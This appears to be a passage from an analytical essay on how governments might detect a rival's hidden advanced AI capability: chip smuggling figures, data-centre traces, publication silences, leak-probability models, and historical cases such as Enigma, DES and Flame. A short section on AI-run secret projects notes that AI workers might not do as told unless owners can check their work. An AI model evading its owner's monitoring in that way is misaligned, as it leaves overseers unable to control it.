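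Analysts can use spending as a rough check on a site's size. Epoch AI estimates a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, a 130 MW site costs about $5 billion. Analysts can look for such sums in company accounts and loans, but would usually find that the money paid for normal expansion. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so $5 billion would be hard to overlook in any one Chinese company's AI business, though it would stand out less in a state budget.

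Customs data are useful because two countries record the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI finds the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The two records can also differ for ordinary reasons, such as how each customs office classifies goods or treats goods in transit. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* points out that some entries gave no weight or insurance and had oddly round values. It adds that chips may pass through Vietnam legitimately, because the country has plants that test them.

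### How many restricted chips are in China

The best-documented estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled to China in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations into chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, which together cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean company called Megaspeed. Epoch AI discounted the total because courts have tested few of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account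 for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. It based that assumption on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and thinks the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. This method gives an estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second method uses reporting on the Chinese grey market by journalists who counted sellers and asked some of them about their trade. Epoch AI multiplied a plausible number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by plausible sales for each (roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year), made a similar calculation for 2025, and added an allowance for buyers who use no middleman. The total was about 700,000 chips.

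The two figures agree more closely than their inputs justify, since both depend heavily on what reporters and prosecutors happened to find, and some of the same chips probably appear in both. Averaging the two, as Epoch AI did, narrows the range but would not remove shared errors. Earlier estimates offer little independent support. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024 by extrapolating from known cases. The newsletter ChinaTalk used that estimate to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's second method also follows the CNAS model.

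In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* takes the 1.5 GW to be the rated power of the chips alone, which would mean 1.5 million of Nvidia's B200s or 2.1 million of its older H200s. That is between 2.1 and about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, well above Epoch AI's range. If the figure includes the rest of the servers, the total is only 1.2 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis has not published its conversion, and its figure also covers a later period, so the two estimates may conflict less than they seem to.

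Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is only about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Nvidia calls the smuggling "a drop in the bucket". The smuggled compute matters more inside China, which has much less. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei lacks advanced memory chips. It finds that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

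Outsiders can sometimes detect restricted chips in use. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of the chips through monitoring software that was visible from outside the network, but could not tell where they were. The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue on a more general method. A model's weights start as random numbers whose pattern depends on the type of chip, and traces of the pattern survive training. DePue found signs of Blackwell chips in the newest models of four Chinese developers. This doesn't show that anyone smuggled the chips, since US rules generally let Chinese companies rent them in other countries. The method also requires the weights, so it can't be used on a model that its owner keeps secret.

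If 660,000 H100 equivalents are a third of China's compute, the country had about two million at the end of 2025. A secret cluster as large as Colossus 2 would have taken more than half of them, and Chinese companies would have noticed the shortage. A cluster of 100,000 would have taken a twentieth. Chip accounting makes the larger cluster very unlikely but provides little evidence about the smaller one. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips alone spans a range of 1.3 million, more than Colossus 2 contains.

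### The complex near Beijing

In early 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military command centre at least ten times the size of the Pentagon. The site covers about 1,500 acres about 30 kilometres southwest of Beijing, and the main construction began in mid-2024, according to Babel. Renny Babiarz, a former US government imagery analyst quoted by Taiwan News, saw signs of several underground facilities joined by passages, but said a fuller assessment needed more information. Asia Times reports that guards turned away the Financial Times's reporters.

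Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council writing in a personal capacity, gives four reasons why the complex could also hold a secret AI data centre. Its official purpose explains the guards, it has room to grow, a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly hide the heat, and training works best at a single large site. These reasons show that a data centre would fit there, but they would apply equally if there were none. We would expect a wartime command centre to be large and have guards and tunnels anyway, so the likelihood ratio of these features is close to 1.

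Power and heat would be better evidence. A command centre needs generators, cooling and some computers, but probably not hundreds of megawatts of power. Computers still give off heat when they are underground. Removing 130 MW of heat with lake water that warms by 10°C takes about three cubic metres of water per second, which would require large pipes and warm the lake near the outlet. Observers could look for the pipes, the warm water and new high-voltage lines.

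Webster's failure to find any computing facilities there is only weak evidence against a data centre. He calls his review preliminary and non-specialist, and early photographs might not show a data centre even if one were planned. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, builders add cooling equipment and substations after the foundations, steel, roof and cladding. At the build times GlobeSt reports for ordinary sites, a data centre begun in mid-2024 would start running between the second half of 2025 and early 2028, and tunnelling would presumably take longer. The public evidence barely changes the probability of a hidden data centre there, which is low, but later photographs could change it a good deal.

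### Looking for sites or counting chips

Researchers disagree about which trace to rely on. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, would put chips first, mainly because of distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model. Google already trained its early Gemini models in more than one data centre. If 20 sites with 5,000 chips each could replace one site with 100,000, observers would have to find sites drawing about 6 MW each, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Even if splitting the work raised the cost by 30 per cent, a government could afford it. In making the case for the Beijing complex, Webster instead assumes that delays between distant sites make one huge campus much better.

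Scher and Thiergart also point out that about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW and that, on 2024 figures, more than 80 per cent of data-centre power went to work other than AI. Inspecting them all would be slow, and governments would resist opening the secret ones. But chips come from fewer than 20 factories, so inspectors could count them as they leave, follow resales, and visit data centres to check that they are still there. Inspectors might also locate future chips roughly by sending them signals from known places and timing the replies, since the delay limits how far away a chip can be.

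Satellites are useful for watching sites because they need no permission. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that photographs reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, photographs cannot show chips through a roof, but they can still confirm construction and give a broad estimate of capacity. Baker and colleagues propose combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites, including checks for hidden rooms.

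Chip accounting is the better method under an agreement that gives inspectors access to factories. A government studying an unwilling rival has no such access, so it must estimate the output of Chinese factories and the number of smuggled chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend using both methods. The most useful figure may be the difference between the estimated total and the number of chips at known sites. Horinger and Ulanqab together hold about 204,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the estimated Chinese total. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary commercial data centres that nobody outside China has listed, and each site that analysts add reduces the number of chips that could be at a secret one.

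### What the machines are doing

Even a complete list of a rival's data centres would not show which ones train models and which ones serve customers. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, TechNode (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter. They say DeepSeek will use the chips to answer customers' requests and has no present plan to train models on them. The site would look the same from above either way. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would struggle to tell the two uses apart from power measurements if the owner wanted to mislead them. Finding out would probably require access to the machines or a source inside the company.

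Chips and power also don't reveal a rival's training methods. At the rate of progress that Scher and Thiergart cite, a laboratory with methods a year ahead of everyone else's could do with Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents what others would need about 240,000 to do. Its buildings, cooling towers and electricity bill would be the same as if it used ordinary methods on those chips.

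## Traces left by people, and by their silence

The people who build an AI system know what it can do, which outsiders can't learn from its chips or its electricity supply. Some of them may talk, and outsiders may notice if they all go quiet at once. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing and concluded that the West had a secret atomic bomb project. He was right, although the silence was weaker evidence than the story suggests.

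### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1940 Flyorov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger. The German invasion of June 1941 halted most Soviet nuclear research, and Flyorov went to train as an air force engineer. A 1995 New York Review of Books article on David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb recounts that he then found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, Flyorov had already sent pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb to Igor Kurchatov, under whom he had worked, and had received no reply.

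Fission was one of the most exciting subjects in physics in 1939, and laboratories in several countries were racing to publish on it. Flyorov probably reasoned that researchers would not all abandon such a subject at once, and that if they had found a chain reaction to be impossible, somebody would have published the result. He would have concluded that they had probably agreed to stop publishing, or been told to, and that the obvious reason was a weapon. His own calculations suggested that a bomb could work, so he also started out thinking a weapon more likely than most of his colleagues did.

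American physicists had in fact begun to censor themselves. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried in early 1939 to persuade laboratories outside the dictatorships to withhold their results. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and it took more than a year for the silence to become fairly complete. According to the US government's official history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), the change came after April 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication. Under this voluntary arrangement, journal editors sent the committee any paper on fission that they had doubts about, and its members decided whether the paper should appear.

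But the best rival explanation, from the same history, is that most American physicists soon moved to war work, and the number of papers reaching the committee fell almost to nothing. Much of the silence that Flyorov noticed in 1942 would have occurred without any bomb project. By November 1941 the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars, while all the uranium contracts together came to about $300,000.

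There were other innocent explanations. Soviet physicists had long complained that news of foreign work reached them late. Scientists also hold back results to avoid being beaten to the next one. Szilard seems to have misjudged one such case. In January 1939 he learned of a telegram describing Joliot's experiments as secret, and took it to be about fission. Joliot did turn out to be working on fission, but Weart finds that he had probably not started when the telegram's recipient, who had been visiting him, left Paris.

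The timing of the silence supports Flyorov's case. According to Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (*Participation in the Soviet Atomic Project*), open papers on uranium disappeared in mid-1940, about a year and a half before the United States entered the war. War work explains the silence in those early months less well than it does in 1942. Flyorov could have tested this explanation by checking whether papers in other branches of physics had declined as quickly.

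The timing also limits what Flyorov could infer from the silence. When the censorship began, the US Army and Navy had provided $6,000 for uranium research, and the decision to expand the work came only in December 1941. A reader who drew Flyorov's conclusion in the autumn of 1940 would have been right that physicists were hiding results, but the research effort they were hiding was small. Flyorov wrote to Stalin four months after the decision to expand, when the same silence happened to conceal a much larger effort.

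American officials meanwhile saw a similar trace in Germany. By April 1940 they had heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. That was true, but Germany later decided, in effect, not to build a bomb. The Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) cites an estimate that only about 1,000 people worked on the German project. Researchers moving to a secret subject showed that a government was interested in it, but not how far the government would pursue it.

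Moscow had been warned before Flyorov's letter. In July 1941 MAUD, a British committee of six physicists, reported that a uranium bomb was feasible. Soviet intelligence had the report by October, almost certainly from John Cairncross, a British civil servant. Moscow did nothing with it at first, partly because German troops were approaching the city and partly because Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after information about German work had arrived by another route. Nobody knows whether he saw Flyorov's letter, though Dyakov and Gurevich report that a different letter from Flyorov reached Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of wartime science.

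### Silence in AI laboratories

The closest AI equivalent would be a laboratory that published regularly on a subject and then stopped. Observers might also notice researchers who stop attending conferences, job advertisements that disappear, or a company that no longer releases its model weights.

When a laboratory stops publishing on a topic, chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. If it had averaged one paper a month, and the papers appeared independently of each other, the probability of six months without one would be e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. A change of policy is much harder to rule out. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important. That rule alone would produce a six-month gap, whether or not the company had made a breakthrough.

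Secrecy is more common in AI companies now than among physicists in 1939. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in 2023, left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. When companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet, their silence is weaker evidence of a hidden capability. American companies also sometimes publicise what they are holding back, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

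The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These restrictions could mean that the researchers knew of a hidden capability, but they could also mean that officials feared the researchers might give away ordinary trade secrets or be detained by the United States. DeepSeek published its R1 model's methods in the journal *Nature* later that year, and its open-weight V4 Pro still trailed American models in 2026. If the restrictions were protecting a large lead, DeepSeek had kept that lead out of its best public model for a year.

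There can be several reasons why a company stops advertising jobs or releasing model weights. It may stop advertising because it has filled its posts, has run short of money or is using AI for junior work. It may stop releasing weights because it wants customers to pay. Business Insider has reported that some people informally watch AI companies' offices, but staff working late can also be preparing for an ordinary product launch.

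A selective silence would be more informative than a general one. If researchers stopped publishing on one promising line of work but continued to publish on other subjects, a company-wide policy would not explain the gap well. If their competitors were still publishing on that line of work, a dead end in the science would not explain it well either. Observers would need to know the field well enough to notice the missing subject, as Flyorov did.

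Older papers can at least show who would be capable of a secret project. Time described a study by two analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, who reconstructed early Soviet atomic work mostly from Russian journals in the Library of Congress. They found that Soviet physicists had begun at about the same time as the Americans. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough that a government could track many of them individually, though it would still have to work out why any of them had stopped publishing.

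### How many people know

A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts give a rough idea of how many people would know about a hidden model. Some contributors may have known only their own part of the work, while executives, officials and suppliers may know a good deal without being listed. The Soviet atomic project involved far more people, over 600,000 by 1951 according to Holloway, though most of them were mining uranium or building plants.

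The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a secret would last. He assumed that each person who knows it has the same small probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident, and that people act independently. If *N* people know the secret, the chance that at least one exposes it in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Grimes used this as the yearly rate of exposure, so that the probability of exposure within *t* years is

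L(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ]).

Grimes estimated *p*, the chance per person per year of a secret being exposed, from three secrets that had come out. These were the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. For PRISM, he assumed that about 30,000 people were involved and that the secret lasted about six years. If exposure had an even chance of happening within six years, the yearly rate was ln 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.116. Spread over about 30,000 people, that gives *p* = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or roughly four in a million. Grimes used this low figure to avoid underestimating how well conspirators keep secrets. The FBI case, with about 500 people over a similar period, gives 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, which is about 60 times as high.

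Suppose 1,254 people, as many as contributed to Gemini, know about a hidden model and keep working on it for five years. With the PRISM value, the yearly rate is about 0.0051 and the chance of exposure in five years is 2.5 per cent. With the FBI value, that chance is 73 per cent. The table also gives results for GPT-4's 287 contributors and for a hypothetical group of 30.

| People who know | Exposed within five years, PRISM value | Exposed within five years, FBI value |
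|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.06% | 3.6% |
| 287 | 0.6% | 29% |
| 1,254 | 2.5% | 73% |

The main objection to the model is that Grimes fitted it to secrets that came out. Nobody can include a secret that is still safe, so the sample probably overstates how often people leak. A second error has the opposite effect. The figure of 30,000 people for PRISM is roughly the NSA's whole staff, and most of them presumably knew nothing about the program. If only 1,000 did, *p* would be 30 times higher. The two errors won't cancel out neatly, so neither column of the table deserves much trust as a forecast. The model is more useful for comparisons. As long as the risk is small, halving the number of people who know, or the time they must keep quiet, roughly halves the chance of exposure.

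Even that depends on people acting independently. One scandal may turn a whole team against its employer, or shared belief in the project may keep everyone quiet. The formula also covers only public exposure, but a rival government needs just one person to tell it privately. The MAUD report stayed secret from the British public but reached Moscow within about three months, although the committee that wrote it had only six members.

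### Getting a source believed

Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work among their six main methods for checking compliance with an AI agreement. They consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

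Governments can try to influence insiders' loyalty. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, he suggests similar rewards, anonymous reporting channels and asylum that covers a whistleblower's family. Such asylum matters most when the rival is a state that could punish relatives. He also mentions lie detectors but notes that scientists have not shown they are reliable for screening staff.

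A source who comes forward must also be believed. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* (2025), a forum post, describes a scenario in which a researcher announces online that AI has begun to improve itself very quickly. The public might well ignore the claim because it has heard so many exaggerated ones about AI. A commenter replied that the researcher would need proof, such as the model's own research, logs of it working unaided or a large amount of internal correspondence. The post's author agreed that such proof made a credible warning somewhat more likely.

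The Soviet record supports the commenter. Beria distrusted the material from Britain partly because it seemed too good. Later, when the physicist Klaus Fuchs sent Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, Soviet scientists still checked everything themselves, which they could do because the description's claims about physics were testable. A stolen AI model would be even better evidence, since the recipient could run it. It is much easier to doubt someone who says such a model exists but has no documents.

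### When AI does the work

All these estimates assume that people do the research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that this may soon change, and that secrecy would then become much easier. The argument depends on four conditions. First, AI systems must be able to replace most researchers and engineers, so that a small group of people can direct thousands of AI workers. Second, the AI workers must keep secrets better than people do. The author expects this because an owner can confine them, record everything they do and erase their memories, which human employees would not tolerate. Third, the company must be able to pay for the work without selling its best model. Fourth, the period of rapid progress must be short, perhaps a few months, so that outsiders have little time to notice. The author concludes that a secret project of this kind is somewhat unlikely but plausible.

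The effect on leaks could be large if the premises hold. With the higher FBI value in Grimes's model, 1,254 people have about a 12 per cent chance of exposing a secret within six months, compared with 0.4 per cent for 30 people.

But even if a company replaced its researchers, builders and suppliers would still know about the data centres, investors would want a reason to provide the money, and managers would have to decide what to do with the results. The post puts the likely cost at between $10 billion and $100 billion, so the investors would be hard to do without, though a company could earn some of the money by selling weaker models. Researchers moved to other work would remember how far the project had got before they left. The post also concedes that a company might need many customers to train its best models, and that foreign intelligence services might find the project anyway.

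These people know different things, which weakens the reply. A builder can confirm that a data centre exists, but satellites may already have shown that. An investor knows what the company has promised. Only the managers, the remaining researchers and perhaps some officials would know how capable the system is, and there might be very few of them. Still, Cairncross was an official, not a physicist, so replacing the physicists would not have stopped him.

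AI workers also create a weakness that human ones do not, because anyone who steals a model's weights has copied the workforce. The records an owner keeps to monitor its AI workers would also be valuable to a spy. And it is less certain that AI workers do as they are told than the post's comparison with human employees implies. According to the post, owners can assign them any task only to the extent that they can check that the work is really being done.

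The premise about speed is the most doubtful. A commenter on the post expected steady acceleration instead of a sudden jump, and thought that if only one or two companies were capable of such a project, governments would know which ones to watch. The author answered that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look sudden from outside, if the company kept releasing models at the usual intervals while its internal work sped up. That seems right about what the public would see, but a government with a source inside the company would see the smooth progress.

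A human source would be worth more as other sources became scarce. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, makes a broader case for human sources. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer writing in his own name, gives three reasons why AI makes them more valuable. First, AI makes satellite analysis and other technical collection cheap enough for everyone, so these methods give less of an advantage. Second, states can use it to flood a rival's intelligence service with false material. For example, a state could hide its real telephone calls among ten times as many fake ones, and a human source might know which were real. Third, if AI makes electronic messages easier to forge or intercept, meeting in person becomes a safer way to communicate.

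Mulligan's claim is about the value of one more source. He accepts that intelligence from human sources as a whole would be worth less if fewer people had access to secrets, and *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a situation in which fewer people do. Sources would also be harder to run, because AI helps security services spot suspicious meetings in huge amounts of camera footage. They would be harder to trust too, because a fraud can use AI to invent convincing reports and documents.

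Mulligan does see one opening for recruiters, because many people who work on AI are uneasy about what they are building, and some may care more about its dangers than about which country leads. He also warns that intelligence officers without basic training in AI may fail to recognise important information when they hear it. If only 30 people knew what a rival's project could do, an agency might get to speak to one of them once, so the officer would need to understand what that person said.

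## Results that only a hidden capability would explain

Flyorov had to rely on the absence of published papers. Observers sometimes have better evidence, a result that hardly anyone could have produced without the hidden capability. Such a signature result needs a very high likelihood ratio. If the base rate is 5 per cent, the ratio must be 171 to raise the probability that the rival has the capability to 90 per cent.

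A result can be strong evidence of a hidden capability even if a rival with the capability would rarely produce it. If a rival with the capability would produce the result one time in ten, and anyone else one time in 10,000, the result is 1,000 times as likely when the capability exists. Seeing it would raise the probability that the rival has the capability from 5 per cent to 98 per cent, while not seeing it would lower the probability only to 4.5 per cent. A nuclear explosion is close to ideal evidence because few other events shake the ground in the same way. Military successes, trading profits and scientific discoveries usually have more than one possible cause.

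### Why German commanders trusted Enigma

During the Second World War, German forces enciphered their radio messages with the Enigma machine. Polish mathematicians had broken the military version in 1932, and British codebreakers built on their work. By September 1941 the British could read U-boat messages about 41 hours after transmission, according to the Naval Submarine League, and by October the delay was 26 hours. Convoys began to avoid the lines of waiting submarines. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, asked the naval staff whether the enemy had the code. On 19 September the staff told him this was out of the question, but ordered an investigation.

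Eight days later, a British submarine turned up at Tarrafal Bay, a remote anchorage in the Cape Verde islands, on the night three U-boats were meeting there. One of the U-boats had radioed details of the meeting four days earlier. Erhard Maertens, the head of naval intelligence, noticed the connection. But the British attack had failed, and he thought a navy that had read the message would have done better. He gave too much weight to the failure. Even if a forewarned submarine would fail only one time in ten, the failure divides the likelihood ratio by ten at most, and the chance that a British submarine would reach that bay on that night by luck was far smaller than one in ten.

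Maertens had made a different mistake in 1940. He listed four unlikely things that all had to happen before the British could exploit material from a sunken U-boat, and concluded that the combination was impossible. This was a reasonable way to assess the risk from captured documents, but the British had another method, which used machines called bombes and guessed words to search for each day's Enigma settings. German cryptanalysts knew such an attack was possible in principle but thought it would take an impractical amount of effort, so they gave the true explanation a probability close to zero before looking at the losses.

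The explanations the Germans preferred were plausible. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* recounts that they blamed the loss of the battleship *Bismarck* on spies and loose talk, and the convoys' escapes on British detection devices such as radar. In early 1943, German forces found a new kind of radar in a bomber shot down at Rotterdam, and British aircraft were using it against U-boats in the Bay of Biscay. The Germans also found papers showing that French Resistance agents reported when submarines left port.

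Dönitz decided that radar accounted for everything except "two or three doubtful cases", according to his war diary, as quoted by the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Those few cases deserved most of his attention, because radar would have caused the other losses whether or not the Allies had broken Enigma. The other losses were about equally likely either way, which gives a likelihood ratio near 1. When convoy SC 127 avoided a group of U-boats, Dönitz suspected an airborne detection device that his crews could not notice. Such a device could explain any loss, so no later loss could have made him give up the idea.

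The Allies supplied other explanations for what they learned by breaking Enigma. British intelligence attributed decoded messages to Boniface, a fictional spy with a network of agents across Germany. Before attacking a ship that codebreakers had located, the Allies often sent a reconnaissance aircraft where the ship's crew would see it. The crew would report the aircraft, and German investigators could then blame it for the sinking instead of suspecting that Enigma had been broken.

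Weak evidence can add up. If ten independent incidents were each 1.5 times as likely if Enigma had been broken, their combined likelihood ratio would be 58, enough to raise a probability of 5 per cent to 75. Radar linked many of the real incidents, so they were not independent and the true ratio would be lower. But the investigators seem to have explained each incident separately and then returned to their original confidence in Enigma. The historian Ratcliff finds that German experts investigated their ciphers many times and certified them as secure every time. The Washington Times (2006) quotes her view that they gave in to wishful thinking.

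Germany could have tested the cipher by changing it and watching whether convoys became easier to find. It came close to doing so in February 1942, when U-boats in the Atlantic received an Enigma with a fourth rotor and the British could not read their messages until December. U-boats did much better that year, but the United States had just entered the war, and poorly protected ships along its coast would have improved the U-boats' results anyway. According to a declassified history hosted by ibiblio, German countermeasures in 1943 and 1944 seem to have guarded against the capture of documents and machines rather than codebreaking.

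### Knowledge hidden in a cipher's design

Observers may also have the evidence for years before they know enough to interpret it. In 1975 the US government published a proposed standard cipher, later called the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM had designed it with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service. DES scrambles messages partly with eight tables of numbers called S-boxes. IBM did not fully explain how it had chosen the numbers, and researchers at Stanford University suspected that the tables might hide a weakness known only to the NSA.

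In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. In a weak cipher, some differences in the output appear more often than chance would predict, and these reveal parts of the key. DES resisted the attack surprisingly well. Biham and Shamir needed about 140 trillion chosen messages to break it, but a few million would have been enough if its S-boxes had contained random numbers.

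Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the numbers to resist it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept this secret because explaining the design would have revealed a method that worked against other countries' ciphers. The S-boxes were thus a signature result, public from 1975. But outsiders could not calculate how unlikely the numbers were without knowing the attack they resisted, so the detection lag was 15 years from publication. The suspicions at Stanford were partly right, since the numbers did depend on secret knowledge, but IBM had used it to make the cipher stronger.

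An unexplained choice can also be ordinary. In 2000 the United States adopted several elliptic curves, equations that computers use to create keys and digital signatures. The NSA had supplied the starting numbers, called seeds, without saying where they came from. In 2014 Menn quoted the cryptographer Ron Rivest in *Experts report potential software "back doors" in U.S. standards* as saying that the curves might contain a back door. Rivest had some reason for suspicion, because he thought another formula linked to the NSA almost certainly had one.

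In October 2026 an unreleased Claude model traced the seeds in less than half an hour. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how the model compared 34 possible arrangements of old random-number generators with the published values. It noticed that certain digits were always zero, which had a 1 in 5,810 probability of happening by chance, and identified the generator as lrand48, which came with ordinary programming tools. The seeds, the generator's starting values, were ten clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

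That makes a deliberate back door less likely but does not rule one out. A year has about 31 million seconds, so someone free to pick the start time could have tried up to 31 million curves in search of a weak one. This would work only if at least about one curve in 31 million were secretly weak. The model also could not explain the seed of one further curve, or how the NSA chose some of the other published values.

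### Evidence that outsiders can take apart

Outsiders can detect a hidden capability much faster when they can examine something its owner made with it. In May 2012 security researchers announced the discovery of Flame, malicious software that had been used to spy on computers in the Middle East. Flame spread partly disguised as a Windows update, with a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft.

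Its makers had forged the certificate by attacking MD5, a method of reducing any file to a short fingerprint. They prepared two certificates with the same fingerprint, so that Microsoft's signature on the harmless one was also valid for the other. Academic researchers had already published such attacks, but when Marc Stevens of the Dutch research institute CWI reconstructed the calculation behind the forgery, he found that it used a different, unpublished method.

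Stevens reported this within two weeks of the announcement, but the forged certificate dated from February 2010, so the attackers had been able to use their method for more than two years. The certificate proved that somebody had expert cryptanalysts and considerable computing power, but did not show who. The Washington Post later attributed Flame to the United States and Israel, citing unnamed officials.

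In late August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose processor was more advanced than American export controls were supposed to let Chinese factories make. The processor could have come from a stockpile of foreign chips bought before the controls. Within days, the Canadian firm TechInsights opened a phone, examined the processor under microscopes, and concluded that China's SMIC had made it with a 7-nanometre-class process. TechInsights had found signs of a similar SMIC process in a cryptocurrency-mining chip a year earlier, so the finding confirmed an existing suspicion. The examination could not show what share of the chips SMIC had to throw away, which greatly affects how many it could supply.

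Flame and the phone both contained evidence of how they were made, but outsiders have much less to examine when an AI model's weights stay private.

### Anonymous players and models

Some AI owners have let outsiders interact with an unannounced system without identifying it. In the last days of 2016, an account that soon took the name "Master" began beating leading Go professionals on Asian game servers. It won 60 games in about a week, including some against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. It answered most moves within seconds, played up to ten games a day, and made opening moves that professionals considered strange.

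The long run of wins showed that "Master" was a machine. A human who beat top professionals nine times in ten would win 60 games in a row only about once in 560 attempts, and no human that strong was known. It was harder to tell whose machine it was, because several companies were building Go programs. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, was the leading candidate because it had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. On 4 January 2017 DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, confirmed that "Master" was a new version of AlphaGo.

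Developers now test unreleased language models under false names on sites where people compare them. In April 2025 a model called Quasar Alpha appeared on the site OpenRouter. Users guessed that OpenAI had made it, because its technical identifiers followed OpenAI's format and its writing resembled that of OpenAI's models. OpenAI soon released it as GPT-4.1. In February 2026 users also correctly traced another such model, Pony Alpha, to Z.ai.

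Observers did worse a month later with Hunter Alpha, which many took to be DeepSeek's next model. It described itself as a Chinese model and seemed about as capable as people expected DeepSeek's to be, but the phone maker Xiaomi had built it. The evidence fitted several other Chinese laboratories as well as it fitted DeepSeek. A model's description of itself is particularly weak evidence, because models are trained on text that other models have written. The mistake did little harm, because anybody could test how good Hunter Alpha was. If a model is hidden, observers who guess the wrong owner may also misjudge how many strong laboratories there are.

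### A higher bar

In 2020, a computer-checked proof of a famous conjecture, found by a machine, would have been hard to explain without an extraordinary hidden AI. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-assisted proofs on several of the best-known problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). The same has happened in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

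Every result of this sort makes the next one less informative about a rival. If a laboratory with no secret model had a 20 per cent chance of solving a certain famous problem within a year, using AI that others also have, a secret model could make success at most 5 times as likely. Five such successes wouldn't be independent, because a team that has found a good way to organise ordinary models is likely to solve several problems. Multiplying the five ratios, which would give up to 3,125, would therefore overstate the evidence.

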